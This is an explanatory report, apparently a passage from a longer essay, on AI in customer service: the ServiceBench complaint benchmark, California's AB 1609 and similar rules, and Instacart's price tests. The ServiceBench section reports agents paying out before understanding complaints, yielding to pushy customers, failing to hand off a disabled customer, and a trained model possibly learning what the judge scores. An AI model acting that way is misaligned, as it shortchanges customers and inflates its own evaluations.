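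Frustrated customers did worst, even though a person took over. The workers sent them fewer messages and did less to find information and offer solutions, possibly because they thought it was too late to fix the chat. Pay may have contributed, since workers earned a quality bonus on ordinary chats but a flat rate per chat on the ones meant for the agent. Some of the 0.93 may also come from the comparison itself, because the software picked out chats where the customer was already annoyed, and these are hard to match with human-only chats that would have gone equally badly.

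The experiment does not test AI on difficult disputes, because Alibaba left non-standard problems to its workers. It also used a 2024 system. A separate experiment by Zhang and Narayandas (2026), which Wang and colleagues cite, comes closer to testing how AI handles complaints. AI assistance improved speed and customers' mood in some chats but performed poorly when the company had to make up for an earlier failure. Well-documented successes with automated complaint handling are much harder to find than successes with routine requests.

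When a company uses AI as the first point of contact, it shouldn't wait for signs of anger before bringing in a person, because the chat is hardest to rescue by then. Gartner (2026) found that only 27% of customers would try a chatbot again after a bad experience, and recommends limiting chatbots to types of issue that they have proved able to resolve. Customers won't do this sorting, since in the 2023 survey they were only 2% more likely to use a chatbot for a return than for a billing dispute. The company has to recognise a message such as "you charged me for something I sent back" and pass it straight to someone who can refund the money, unless it has evidence that its AI settles such disputes correctly.

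## ServiceBench: testing AI agents on 2,500 complaints

Klarna's averages and Alibaba's experiment reveal little about how well LLMs handle difficult complaints. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) tests this directly with ServiceBench, a set of 2,500 complaints that an AI agent has to settle in conversation with a simulated customer. The better agents usually found a reasonable remedy, but agents often offered money before they knew much about what had gone wrong. Written procedures and extra training helped a lot, so the results support preparing agents carefully more than they support keeping complaints with people permanently.

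### How the test works

The researchers started from about 160,000 public exchanges on X (formerly Twitter) between customers and the support accounts of companies such as Delta, Hilton, Walmart and Uber. They sorted the complaints into 184 categories across five industries: airlines, hotels, restaurants, retail, and ride-hailing and delivery. Posts on X leave out most of the story, so the researchers generated a fuller account around the facts of each real complaint, inventing many of the details. They then picked and edited 2,500 cases by hand from 14,373 candidates.

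GPT-5 plays the customer in the main test. It receives the whole story, which averages about 290 words, and what the customer would consider fair. The AI agent receives only a short summary of the complaint and the company's own record. The customer opens with a message of 10 to 50 words and reveals more as the conversation goes on, depending partly on the agent's questions. The conversation ends when the customer accepts the agent's handling or gives up.

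The agent may promise a refund of up to the price paid, compensation for losses the failure caused, and a goodwill payment of up to $200. Its instructions tell it to ask relevant questions when needed and to use the smallest remedy that deals with the problem. A generous company policy therefore can't explain why an agent pays before it understands the complaint.

### Three kinds of fairness

ServiceBench takes its scores from research on service recovery, which is what a company does to put things right after a failure. One of the studies behind it is by Smith, Bolton and Wagner (1998), in *A Model of Customer Satisfaction with Service Encounters Involving Failure and Recovery*. They examined how customers respond to compensation, speed and apologies, and whether it matters who starts the recovery. Researchers in this field distinguish three kinds of fairness, or "justice":

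- **Interactional justice** is about how the company treats the customer. An agent loses points for stock phrases, for asking about things it already knows, and for going in circles.
- **Procedural justice** is about how the process runs. Vague promises to "escalate" the case and unrealistic deadlines lower the score.
- **Distributive justice** is about whether the outcome is fair, given the failure and the harm it did. An agent can score well without paying anything, and doesn't lose points for refusing an excessive demand.

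GPT-5 also serves as the judge and scores the finished conversation from 1 to 5 on each of these. The overall score is the plain average. For example, GPT-5 as an agent averaged 3.31 for treatment, 3.50 for process and 3.82 for outcome on airline complaints, so its overall score was (3.31 + 3.50 + 3.82) ÷ 3 = 3.54.

Real customers don't weigh the three equally. Gelbrich and Roschk's *A Meta-Analysis of Organizational Complaint Handling and Customer Responses* (2011) combined 87 studies and found that a fair outcome mattered most for customers' satisfaction with how their complaint was handled. Fair treatment mattered slightly more than a fair outcome for their satisfaction with the company as a whole, which was the main source of loyalty. A company that pays fairly but explains nothing may therefore lose the customer even after settling the complaint.

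### How the agents scored

Ng and colleagues tested seven models. The table gives the overall scores of the two best, along with two older OpenAI models.

| Industry | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 3.54 | 3.61 | 2.85 | 2.40 |
| Hotels | 3.43 | 3.55 | 2.85 | 2.32 |
| Restaurants | 3.70 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 2.61 |
| Retail | 3.73 | 3.68 | 3.02 | 2.46 |
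| Ride-hailing and delivery | 3.53 | 3.75 | 2.91 | 2.38 |

All seven models scored higher on outcomes than on treatment or process. GPT-5's outcome scores were 19% higher than its treatment scores and 13% higher than its process scores. Paying customers more goodwill didn't reliably raise scores. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, offered about 40% more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but scored lower in every industry.

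A customer's acceptance was a poor sign of good handling. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, got about three-quarters of its simulated customers to accept a resolution, but its average score was only about 2.5. A company that counts accepted resolutions could miss many badly handled complaints.

Agents did best where the remedy was fairly obvious, as with a wrong product or a botched delivery. They did worst on complaints that needed investigation or coordination, such as baggage that an airline had failed to follow up on (2.50) and hotel room assignments (2.58). Disputed charges were among the ten best categories, at 3.32, although few of the customers in Gartner's 2023 survey had got a billing dispute resolved. One likely reason for the difference is that ServiceBench gives the agent a tidy case record, while a real billing dispute often requires finding out which record is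 right.

### Paying before asking

Ng and colleagues call it "premature goodwill commitment" when an agent offers goodwill early to close a complaint instead of dealing with the problem. To measure it, they split each customer's story into separate facts and counted how many had come out before the first offer.

Qwen3-32B made its first offer in turn one in 92% of cases. Across all its offers, it had received about 19% of the facts on average. GPT-4o mini offered goodwill in turn one in 63% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made its first offer later, but still within two turns in 79% of cases, having received about 26% of the facts on average.

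These percentages somewhat understate what the agents knew, because they leave out the company's record and the summary of the complaint. If the record shows that a restaurant charged for a meal it never delivered, an agent can refund the money without knowing how the customer's evening went. But the purpose of goodwill is to acknowledge what the failure meant to the customer, which the company's record rarely covers.

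Most of the models offered more money for more serious complaints. GPT-5, for example, offered an average of about $42 for the least serious group and $60 for the most serious. But the agents often based an offer on a rough value for that type of complaint before learning about the particular customer.

In one of the published conversations, a hotel guest writes that her shower would not shut off, maintenance couldn't fix it and she had to change rooms at 1 a.m. She lost sleep, and it affected her plans for the next morning. She says she wants more than an apology and asks what happened. The agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, apologises, refunds the night's $169, adds a $100 credit and asks how her plans were affected.

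She replies that she was exhausted when she started an early hike, which was supposed to be the main part of her trip. She also says she still doesn't understand why maintenance couldn't stop the shower or why she had to move so late. The agent responds to none of this. It tells her how the refund and the credit will arrive, and says it is glad to have made things right and looks forward to her next stay. She thanks it but says she wishes someone had explained what happened.

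The agent's mistake was treating the payment as the end of the case, not making it. *Consumer Evaluations of Responses to Complaints* (Goodwin and Ross, 1990) argues that an apology can't make up for the lack of something tangible such as a refund, and many guests would be pleased to get $269 within minutes. Under ServiceBench's definitions, the conversation probably counts as an agreement because the guest accepted the money and stopped asking. But nobody has found out why the water kept running, and the next guest may have the same problem. If the agent didn't know the cause, it could have said so and arranged for someone to send her an explanation by a given date.

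An early offer can also turn a complaint into haggling. In another conversation, a traveller had paid $399 for an airline lounge membership that didn't cover her flight. Qwen3-32B offered her $50, then $200, then $300, which was above its limit, before going back down to $200. She still left to dispute the charge and complain to the US Department of Transportation. AI sellers that negotiate prices can also concede too much under pressure.

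A question is useful only if its answer could change what the company does, so telling the agent to ask more questions would not be enough. GPT-5 offered a $30 credit to a man whose hotel booking had vanished, and asked for more details in five later replies, including the room type and the subtotal. He had already given the main facts and wanted to know what had failed.

### Missing information, quiet customers and angry ones

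To find out how much of the problem came from missing information, Ng and colleagues gave some agents the customer's full story at the start. These agents scored higher on all three measures, engaging more directly with the complaint, showing more empathy and offering moderately more goodwill. This suggests that the agents are better at handling a complaint than at investigating one.

A company can use this result with current models. A complaint form could ask what happened, what the customer lost and what would put it right, and pass the answers to the agent before it replies. This won't work for everyone, because some customers will give very short answers.

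ServiceBench also varied the customers' manner, so that they were either assertive or passive, and either warm or cold. With passive customers, agents often stalled, waiting for information that never came. Highly aggressive customers pushed agents into conceding too much. Two guests with the same broken shower could therefore get different results because one complains more forcefully. Employees may well give in to forceful customers too, but when one agent handles every complaint, customers can share what works on it.

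Requiring staff to approve larger goodwill payments would limit what pushy customers can gain. It would not help quiet customers, whose cases might never reach those staff. To find these cases, a company would have to look through complaints that closed quickly after little discussion.

### How much procedures and training help

Every model in the test performed better with a written procedure. Ng and colleagues worked with people from the hospitality and service industries to prepare step-by-step procedures and examples of past cases, and gave the agents either or both.

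| Model | No guidance | Past cases | Written procedure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.45 | 3.67 | 3.92 | 3.58 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.50 | 3.51 | 3.90 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.98 | 3.00 | 3.40 | 3.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.41 | 2.59 | 2.84 | 2.49 |

GPT-5's gain of 0.47 points came mostly from better treatment of the customer, and its average goodwill payment hardly changed. The share of customers who gave up on DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 11% to 2% when it had a procedure. Adding past cases to the procedure removed most of the benefit, possibly because the models struggled to reconcile specific cases with general rules. Companies often give an agent every document they have, which here would have been worse than giving it the procedure alone.

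*Beyond IVR* (2026) reports a similar benefit from structure. It tests how well agents follow a company's policy in 703 customer support conversations. An agent design that explicitly controlled the policy steps did much better than one with a fixed prompt, and even let GPT-4o mini beat the larger GPT-4o. The test isn't specific to complaints, but handling them involves a good deal of rule-following.

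Ng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a model small enough for many companies to run themselves. They first trained it to imitate 5,125 good replies, then used 1,018 pairs of better and worse replies to train it to favor the better ones. They tested it on complaints that were not in its training data.

The small model's score rose from 2.95 to 3.58, slightly above GPT-5 (3.44) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (3.47). Its average goodwill payment fell from $86 to $45, and the share of customers who gave up fell from 21% to 4%. It still trailed both larger models on fair outcomes, but caught up overall by treating customers better and running a clearer process. People who say complaints need a human most often cite weaknesses in these two areas.

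Part of this gain may come from the model learning what the judge scores highly, because the researchers took its training examples from conversations that had scored at least 3 on every measure. They also picked the examples by hand, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. A trial with real customers would show how much of the improvement carries over.

When the researchers had agents criticise and revise their own replies before sending them, scores consistently fell, and the revisions often made a reasonable reply worse. Companies should therefore be careful about replacing human review with an agent's review of its own replies.

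### How far the results carry over

The experiment's largest gap is that no people handled the same complaints. An average employee might score 3.2 or 4.2 out of 5, so an agent's 3.5 could be better or worse than human work. The Air Canada staff who left Moffatt waiting for a refund would probably have scored poorly on process. Without a human score, ServiceBench can show which mistakes a company should expect from these agents, but not that it should prefer people for complaints.

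The scores also depend on the judge. Ng and colleagues had four LLMs score the same conversations, and GPT-5's average score as an agent ranged from 3.64 to 4.48 depending on the judge. Each judge favoured models from its own family, though GPT-5 did so least. The ranking of the agents stayed broadly the same across judges, and the scores GPT-5 gave agreed fairly well with those of three human raters. Comparisons between models, or between the same model with and without a procedure, are therefore more trustworthy than any single score.

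Those raters were reading other people's conversations. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in airline and retail tasks and then rate the agent they had dealt with. An LLM judge gave the same conversations higher ratings than they did, particularly on how human the agent seemed and whether they would use it again. If ServiceBench's judge has the same bias, its scores overstate how happy real customers would be with their treatment.

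Simulated customers are also easier to serve than real ones. Zhou and colleagues compared their participants with 31 LLM simulators and found that the simulators were too polite, gave too much information at once and rarely blamed the agent for mistakes. The agent succeeded in 64% of tasks with people and in up to 78% with simulators. ServiceBench avoids some of this by having the simulated customer hold information back, and experienced service workers rated its customers 4.12 out of 5 for realism.

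ServiceBench may still underestimate how many people would give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied 2,790 real sales conversations at a Chinese matchmaking service. At selected points, Chen had an LLM write the customer's next message and compared it with the real one. Among people who did not buy, 25% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with only 14% of the simulated ones. Selling is different from handling complaints, and ServiceBench's customers do sometimes leave, but a tired customer who closes the chat without a word is hard to simulate in either setting.

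ServiceBench's agents also never had to use a company's systems. They could promise a refund without issuing it, whereas a working agent has to find the right order and change the right record. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests sixteen models on this kind of work. Customer support was the hardest area, with an average success rate of 56%, compared with 77% for travel, the next hardest. A company that lets an agent settle complaints alone faces these errors as well as the ones ServiceBench measures.

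On the other hand, the results may understate what current models can do, because the test included none of the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-5, from 2025, scored about 0.6 points higher than GPT-4o, from 2024. Newer models have improved quickly on routine service tasks. *Salesforce Koa* (2026) reports 54% for GPT-4.1 and 84% for GPT-5.5 on a test with airline, retail and telecom customers, although most of that gain was in telecom and the airline score rose only from 56% to 63%. On *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese test covering the same three industries, Claude Fable 5 scored between 84.5 and 99.4.

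High scores on such tests don't guarantee good complaint handling. Zhou and colleagues used an earlier test of this type, which checks whether the agent left the company's database in the correct state. People judged a third of the passing conversations unsuccessful or only partly successful. Stronger models would probably do better on ServiceBench too, but nobody has published their scores.

### Who should ask the questions

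Ng and colleagues warn that companies could misuse their benchmark to justify fully automated complaint handling where the consequences are serious. They strongly discourage such automation without human oversight, checks against the company's own policies and safeguards for the customers affected. The warning is reasonable, since even a perfect score would not show that an agent can apply a particular company's rules.

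Oversight also matters because some complaints need a decision that the agent has no power to make. In one of the published conversations, a 71-year-old wheelchair user reports that a driver refused to help him and insulted him. He asks the company to keep the driver off accessible rides during its review. The agent offers a $50 credit and repeats that it can't confirm any restriction, until he says he will go to the regulators. He needed someone who could suspend the driver, so a more polite agent would not have helped him much. The agent should have transferred him to someone with that power once he asked for the restriction.

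ServiceNow's *Customer Service Management accelerate complaint case handling AI agent collection* (2025) describes software that receives, sorts and summarises complaints and proposes solutions, working alongside human complaint staff. A person still makes the payment decision, but the AI does much of the questioning, which ServiceBench's agents did poorly. An employee who approves a $100 credit from a summary containing a fifth of the story is missing the same facts as the agent. For serious complaints, the employee should read the customer's own messages and be able to ask a question before approving anything.

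## California's right to reach a person, and similar rules elsewhere

From 1 January 2027, Californians will have a legal right to ask to speak to a person at a large company, but not to have a person decide their complaint. Most rules on automated customer service elsewhere have the same limit. They require companies to give customers a person to talk to, but still allow software to refuse a refund.

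### What AB 1609 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, on 28 September 2026. Its author, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, first proposed a five-minute limit for reaching a person (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026). The final text allows 15 minutes or a booked call (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026).

The law covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally, and protects customers whose account address is in California. It applies to ordinary phone lines as well as to AI, so switching off a chatbot doesn't exempt a company.

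A company may not present a chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is a chatbot if a reasonable person would probably be misled. During regular business hours, the company must offer a simple way to ask for a person on every customer service channel, such as a menu option or a commonly understood command. It must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or to give a specific appointment within one business day. Once the customer is connected, the company must try to keep each hold to 15 minutes and total waiting time to one hour. Pharmacies may instead return a phone call within one business hour.

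The "good faith" wording makes these limits less strict. A company complies if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to meet them, even if a particular customer waits 40 minutes. Emergencies and system outages also excuse a company that misses the limits. The 15-minute limit does not apply to emails, web forms or voicemail, and no company has to open a phone line if it had none on 1 January 2027. The law exempts hospitals, credit bureaus, business-to-business lines, free versions of paid services, and some phone and water services that already follow state service rules.

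Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, although National Law Review notes that customers may try to base a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law on a violation. Penalties are up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. When the bill still had its five-minute limit, Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised it as both too rigid and hard to enforce. The final law is less rigid, but it still doesn't require companies to record how long customers wait, which a prosecutor would need to know.

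### A disputed charge, step by step

Suppose a large retailer charges a customer in Fresno twice for one $89 pair of boots. She opens the retailer's chat at 2:10 p.m. on a Tuesday.

| What happens | What AB 1609 requires of the retailer | What the retailer may automate |
|---|---|---|
| She describes the double charge to a chatbot. | It must not pass the chatbot off as human. | The whole conversation |
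| The AI checks the order and refuses the refund. | Nothing | The investigation and the decision |
| She types "agent" at 2:20 p.m. | It must try to connect her by 2:35 p.m. or book a call within one business day. | Booking the call and summarising the case |
| An employee puts her on hold to look into it. | It must try to keep each hold to 15 minutes and all waiting to an hour. | Looking up the records and drafting the reply |
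| The employee repeats the refusal. | Nothing more | Any further review |

The retailer still owes her the $89 under ordinary contract and consumer law, which AB 1609 leaves in place. But it has complied with AB 1609 even if the employee had no power to pay her, because the statute defines a "customer service agent" as any natural person who provides service or support on the company's behalf. The definition doesn't require the agent to have any authority, or even access to the earlier conversation.

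Legislators knew about this gap because the California Chamber of Commerce, or CalChamber (2026), had asked them in a June letter to clarify whether customers could be connected to any live representative or only to one qualified and able to resolve the issue. The final definition does not require the representative to be qualified or able to resolve the issue. Legislators also dropped an early requirement that companies set up a complaints process for customers who could not get help from a person.

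### New York City's proposal

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed its own rule on 20 October 2026. Its commissioner, Samuel Levine, said companies had used technology to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*).

New York City's proposal would let customers reach a person in a single step, such as pressing 0, without going through more menus or giving a reason, rather than setting a 15-minute limit. If nobody is free or the queue is unreasonably long, the business would have to explain how else to get human help, for example by leaving a message with a stated response time, according to Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026). A business without such a route would face a rebuttable presumption of deceptive conduct, meaning the city would assume a violation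 unless the business could show otherwise, according to National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*.

New York would also regulate the quality of automated answers. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) describes a ban on advertising customer service and then repeatedly giving customers irrelevant menus or "unresponsive, irrelevant, or erroneous information". A business could break this rule even if the customer never asked for a person. Steven Fulop, who heads the business group Partnership for New York City, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had solved a problem. That's a fair question for disputes, because a customer who is not owed a refund may also feel that the chatbot failed, but an endless loop of menus is much easier to identify.

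Fines would start at $525 and rise to $3,500 for a third violation within two years, and customers could receive compensation. The city's announcement gives no minimum company size, according to Under30CEO's *AI Customer Service Rules*, so a small shop with a chatbot might have to comply. Airlines and national banks would be exempt because they answer to federal regulators, so the rule would not have covered Moffatt's complaint against Air Canada.

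Businesses would have to keep records of each interaction for three years. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* reports that these would show whether the system offered a transfer, whether the customer accepted, and whether the transfer led to a person, a queue or another option. Businesses would also have to count interactions with customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. That could expose some of the failures that averages like Klarna's hide. But Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* points out that the records would not show whether the person then corrected the charge.

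The rule is not in force. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) still listed it as a proposal on 26 November. Lawyers' accounts give different dates for the public hearing, with 19 November in National Law Review and 18 December in Legal 500.

### Deadlines for an answer in Brazil and Spain

A right to reach someone quickly is of limited use if the company can then take months to answer the complaint. Brazil and Spain also set a deadline for the answer.

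| | Where it applies | Reaching a person | Answering the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1609 | Businesses with over $500 million in revenue | 15 minutes or a booked call | No deadline |
| New York City, proposed rule | Most businesses serving city residents | One step, no fixed time | No fixed deadline |
| Brazil, Decree 11,034 of 2022 | Federally regulated services, such as telecoms and banking | A person available by phone at least eight hours a day | Seven days |
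| Spain, Law 10/2025 | Large companies and providers of essential services | 95% of calls answered within three minutes on average | 15 working days |

Spanish companies have until late December 2026 to adapt to the rules, which bar them from using an answering machine or similar system as their only customer service channel. In Spain, the customer with the double charge would be entitled to an answer within about three weeks. Neither country's rules require a person to write that answer, so an AI system could write it on the first day.

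Dutch regulators reached a similar position without a new law. In October 2025 the consumer authority and the data protection authority jointly said companies with customer service chatbots must let people speak to an employee. The regulators also said a chatbot must not pose as a person or give evasive or incorrect answers, and they asked the European Commission for clearer rules.

Those rules could come through the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law that may include a right to human contact. Its content is not settled, and the European Parliament and member states would have to agree to it. The EU already has a narrower right for financial services sold at a distance, which lets customers using a firm's chatbot or other online tool ask for a person before they sign the contract.

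In the UK, the CMA's guidance of March 2026 creates no right to reach a person and relies instead on regular review of what AI agents do. Such a review can reveal that an agent wrongly refuses every double-charge claim, a pattern no single customer could detect, but it may come too late for the customer who needs the $89 this week. A business needs both regular review and handoff to a person, because they catch different errors.

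### When a chatbot misses a legal claim

A bank customer can trigger a legal deadline with ordinary words. In 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reported in *Chatbots in consumer finance* that all of the ten largest US commercial banks were using chatbots in customer service, and that about 37% of the US population had interacted with a bank's chatbot in 2022. The CFPB warned that a chatbot may fail to recognise that a customer is invoking a federal right.

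For example, a customer might write, "I never made this $89 payment." Under US rules on electronic payments, a customer who reports an unauthorised debit doesn't need to use a special form or legal language. The bank generally has to investigate within ten business days. If a chatbot treats the message as a question about an unfamiliar shop name and explains how to look up merchants, the customer may think the bank is investigating when nobody has opened a case.

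Better language models should make this mistake less often than the chatbots of 2023. Banks can also program their systems to open a case for any message that might be a dispute. Neither measure needs a person to decide the dispute, but a person is useful when the customer notices that the bank has misunderstood.

The CFPB's warning has little force of its own now. It was a report, not a rule, and the agency has moved its announcement to its website's archive. In August 2024 the White House promised that the CFPB would start writing a rule to let customers reach a person by pressing one button. The agency never published a proposal, according to *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*. The duty to investigate payment errors comes from older law and still applies.

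### Laws that give a person a say in the decision

None of the customer service rules above requires a person to decide a complaint. More general laws on automated decisions come closer.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Where an exception for contracts or consent allows such a decision, they can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. Under the data protection authorities' guidelines, the person reviewing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it. AB 1609 has no equivalent. But an $89 refund may well be too minor to count as a significant effect, so the European rule applies more clearly to a refused loan than to most retail complaints.

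A similar right takes effect in Colorado on 1 January 2027. Customers can ask for "meaningful human review" when an automated system has materially influenced an important decision that went against them, such as one about a loan. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* explains that the company has to provide the review only as far as is commercially reasonable, given the possible harm, the cost and the availability of qualified staff. A company that declines must support its reasons with specific evidence. A federal court order restricts enforcement while a lawsuit continues.

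Colorado's law lets an automated decision take effect before any review. A borrower who is refused a new repayment plan has to ask for the review, and may miss a payment in the meantime. Requiring approval beforehand would protect borrowers who don't know they can object, but would make everyone else wait. A later review is usually enough for an $89 refund, since the company can still pay the money back, but it is a weaker safeguard when the first decision does harm that a later payment can't repair.

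### Rushed calls, security and cost

CalChamber's best-known objection is that a fixed time limit pushes employees to rush one call to get to the next. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) records the same argument from InternetWorks, an industry group. AB 1609 limits holds and queues but not the length of the conversation, so an employee may spend an hour on one case. But a manager who watches only the 15-minute figure may well push for shorter calls. At Alibaba, workers who took over frustrated customers from the AI made less effort to find a solution, and a growing queue is unlikely to improve that.

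The option to book a call removes much of this pressure. If 600 customers ask for a person in the hour after a billing error, a company with 50 employees can't speak to all of them within 15 minutes, but it can spread the calls over the next business day. This works for a double charge but badly for a traveller who learns at 11 p.m. that the hotel has no record of the booking, when the company's regular business hours may also be over.

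Opponents also say that handling account problems by phone creates security risks, such as call recordings that may contain sensitive information. This is a good reason to check identity through a secure web page, but a weak one for denying access to a person, because AB 1609 lets a company without a phone line connect customers with staff in other ways. For example, an employee can wait in the chat while the customer confirms their identity.

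In April, CalChamber (2026) predicted "massive costs" from an earlier version of the bill. Using the invented costs from the first section, suppose a company with $500 million in revenue has a million contacts a year, and the law moves 150,000 of them from AI at $0.50 each to employees at $6.00 each. The extra cost is 150,000 × $5.50 = $825,000, or less than 0.2% of revenue. Staffing for busy hours would add to this, and the burden would be greater for a company with thin margins or many more contacts per sale. The software is a smaller obstacle, since PYMNTS reports that Salesforce and Genesys already sell systems that transfer a conversation and its history to an employee.

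InternetWorks argued that the bill would push companies away from helpful chatbots and towards help pages and forums. The final law makes that less likely, because a company that drops its chatbot must still offer a person. But emails and web forms have no 15-minute limit, so a company might steer customers towards them, and those customers could get slower service than before.

The bill's sponsor also has an interest in the outcome. It is a district of the Communications Workers of America, a union that gains if companies employ more people to answer customers. The committee's analysis is hardly neutral either, as it includes the claim that "everybody hates" customer service chatbots. In it, the committee cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, 81% of whom would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Only 28% of that group, or about 23% of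 everyone surveyed, would wait more than five minutes. If real customers behave the same way, many of those who want a person will give up well before the 15 minutes are over.

### A person who cannot change the outcome

Zbur said customers deserve "a real human who can understand their situation and help solve the problem". Even an employee with no authority over refunds can sometimes do that. If the AI refused the $89 refund because it searched under the wrong order number, the employee can correct the number and run the request again. An employee can also recognise that a confused message about a "hot" charger is a safety report.

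If the refusal came from a company policy or a judgement about the customer's honesty, the same employee can only repeat it. According to National Law Review, Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown, doubts for this reason that New York's rule will solve many problems, and warns that its costs may raise prices. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* supports that right but also wants the human to have the authority to make a decision, which California does not require. Moffatt's months of emails with Air Canada employees support both arguments. Connecting a customer who has a complaint to an employee with no power to resolve it meets the wording of AB 1609 but not its purpose.

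ServiceBench's agents gave too much to aggressive customers, and employees with unlimited authority may do the same at the end of a long shift. A company could instead let the first employee overturn refusals of up to $200, say, and name a colleague to decide larger cases. Under AB 1609, time spent waiting for that colleague already counts towards the one-hour limit.

The results should show whether employees really have this authority. Suppose that in a year, 5,000 customers ask a person to reconsider an automated refusal, and the employees overturn none. The AI may have been right every time, but if an independent check of 200 of those cases finds 10 wrong refusals, then about 250 of the 5,000 were probably wrong, and the employees lacked the power, information or time to correct them. New York could make this check possible by adding whether the person changed the outcome to the records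 it wants businesses to keep.

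## Instacart: different shoppers, different prices for the same groceries

A right to reach a person only helps customers who know that something is wrong. In September 2025, two people using Instacart, a US grocery delivery and pickup platform, could look up the same eggs at the same store at the same time and see prices 20% apart. Nothing on the screen showed that the prices differed. Instacart says it assigned these prices at random, and investigators found no evidence that personal data was used. The case therefore shows which objections to per-customer pricing remain when the seller isn't known to use personal data.

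### What the price tests were for

Instacart bought Eversight, a maker of price-testing software, in 2022. Retailers on the platform could use the software to measure price sensitivity, or how much sales of a product fall when its price rises. According to Instacart, customers were randomly assigned to groups by product category and store, and for a short time some saw slightly higher prices than before and others slightly lower ones. Instacart said that ten US retailers, all of which already charged more on the platform than in their shops, were running such tests.

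In an invented example, a carton of milk and a box of fancy crackers each cost a shop $3.00. The shop shows half its customers a price of $4.00 for each item and the other half $4.40. Each item has 1,000 buyers at $4.00, but at $4.40 the crackers have 900 and the milk has only 650. The higher price raises the shop's profit on crackers from $1,000 to $1,260 and cuts its profit on milk from $1,000 to $910. The shop will probably then charge everyone $4.40 for crackers and $4.00 for milk. Testing both prices at once is more reliable than trying one in March and the other in April, because a holiday or a storm affects both groups equally.

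Instacart presented the tests as a way to find out where customers care most about low prices. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025) reports that Instacart's advertising to retailers promised 1% to 3% more sales and 2% to 5% more "incremental margin", the extra profit on each additional sale. Both descriptions can be true, since the shop in the example makes its extra money on the crackers. Instacart marketed Eversight as AI, although putting customers into random groups doesn't require AI. The software mainly made it practical to run many small tests across a whole network of stores.

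### Shopping at the same moment

Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive think tank, published its report on 9 December 2025 with Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, and More Perfect Union, a non-profit news organisation. Groundwork and Consumer Reports campaign against this kind of pricing, but their method was a sound way to detect it.

In each of five tests, volunteers opened the Instacart page of a single Safeway or Target store in Seattle, Saint Paul, Washington, D.C., or North Canton, Ohio. They added the same 18 to 20 items to their carts, took screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying. Everyone in a test shopped from the same store at the same time, so neither local pricing nor price changes during the day could explain the differences between shoppers. Four tests took place over video calls. In the fifth, the volunteers sat together in a conference room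 about a mile from the store and got much the same results, so their own locations were not the cause either.

KSL's *Instacart's AI technology is hiking prices as much as 20%* mentions 437 participants, while Lozo (2025), in *Instacart may be jacking up your grocery prices using AI, study shows*, gives about 200. According to the report, 437 people took part, but the researchers analysed only 193 submissions after discarding those with missing items, the wrong size of box or the wrong store. That is enough to show that prices differed, since two correct screenshots can do so, but it is a weaker basis for percentages at a single store. The video tests produced about 45 usable submissions each, so "8% of shoppers" means three or four people.

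Different shoppers saw different prices for 74% of the items. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Some of the differences cancelled out within a cart, but many did not, because shoppers fell into a handful of groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for any given item.

| Store | Lowest total listed | Highest total listed | Gap |
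|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Target, North Canton | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |
| Safeway, Washington (first store) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington (second store) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |

A smaller check in November, with 88 volunteers and two products, found similar differences at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

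Two neighbours comparing prices on their phones could easily have missed the differences. At the Seattle Safeway, 62% of shoppers saw a box of Wheat Thins at $4.89, 22% at $4.69, 8% at $4.31 and 8% at $3.99. Two random shoppers would have seen the same price about 45% of the time (0.62² + 0.22² + 0.08² + 0.08²). The chance that ten shoppers would all have seen the same price is below 1%.

The screenshots also showed different "original" prices for the same discounted item, which a comparison of final prices would have missed. Everyone at one Washington Safeway saw ketchup on sale for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. They would all have paid the same, but some would have thought they were getting a better deal. As with Woolworths' "was/now" tickets in Australia, it matters whether the shop had really charged the "original" price.

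### Did the tests cost a family $1,200 a year?

The most quoted number from the investigation is $1,200 a year for a household of four. It starts from Instacart's own estimate of grocery spending:

$363 per person per month × 4 people × 12 months = $17,424

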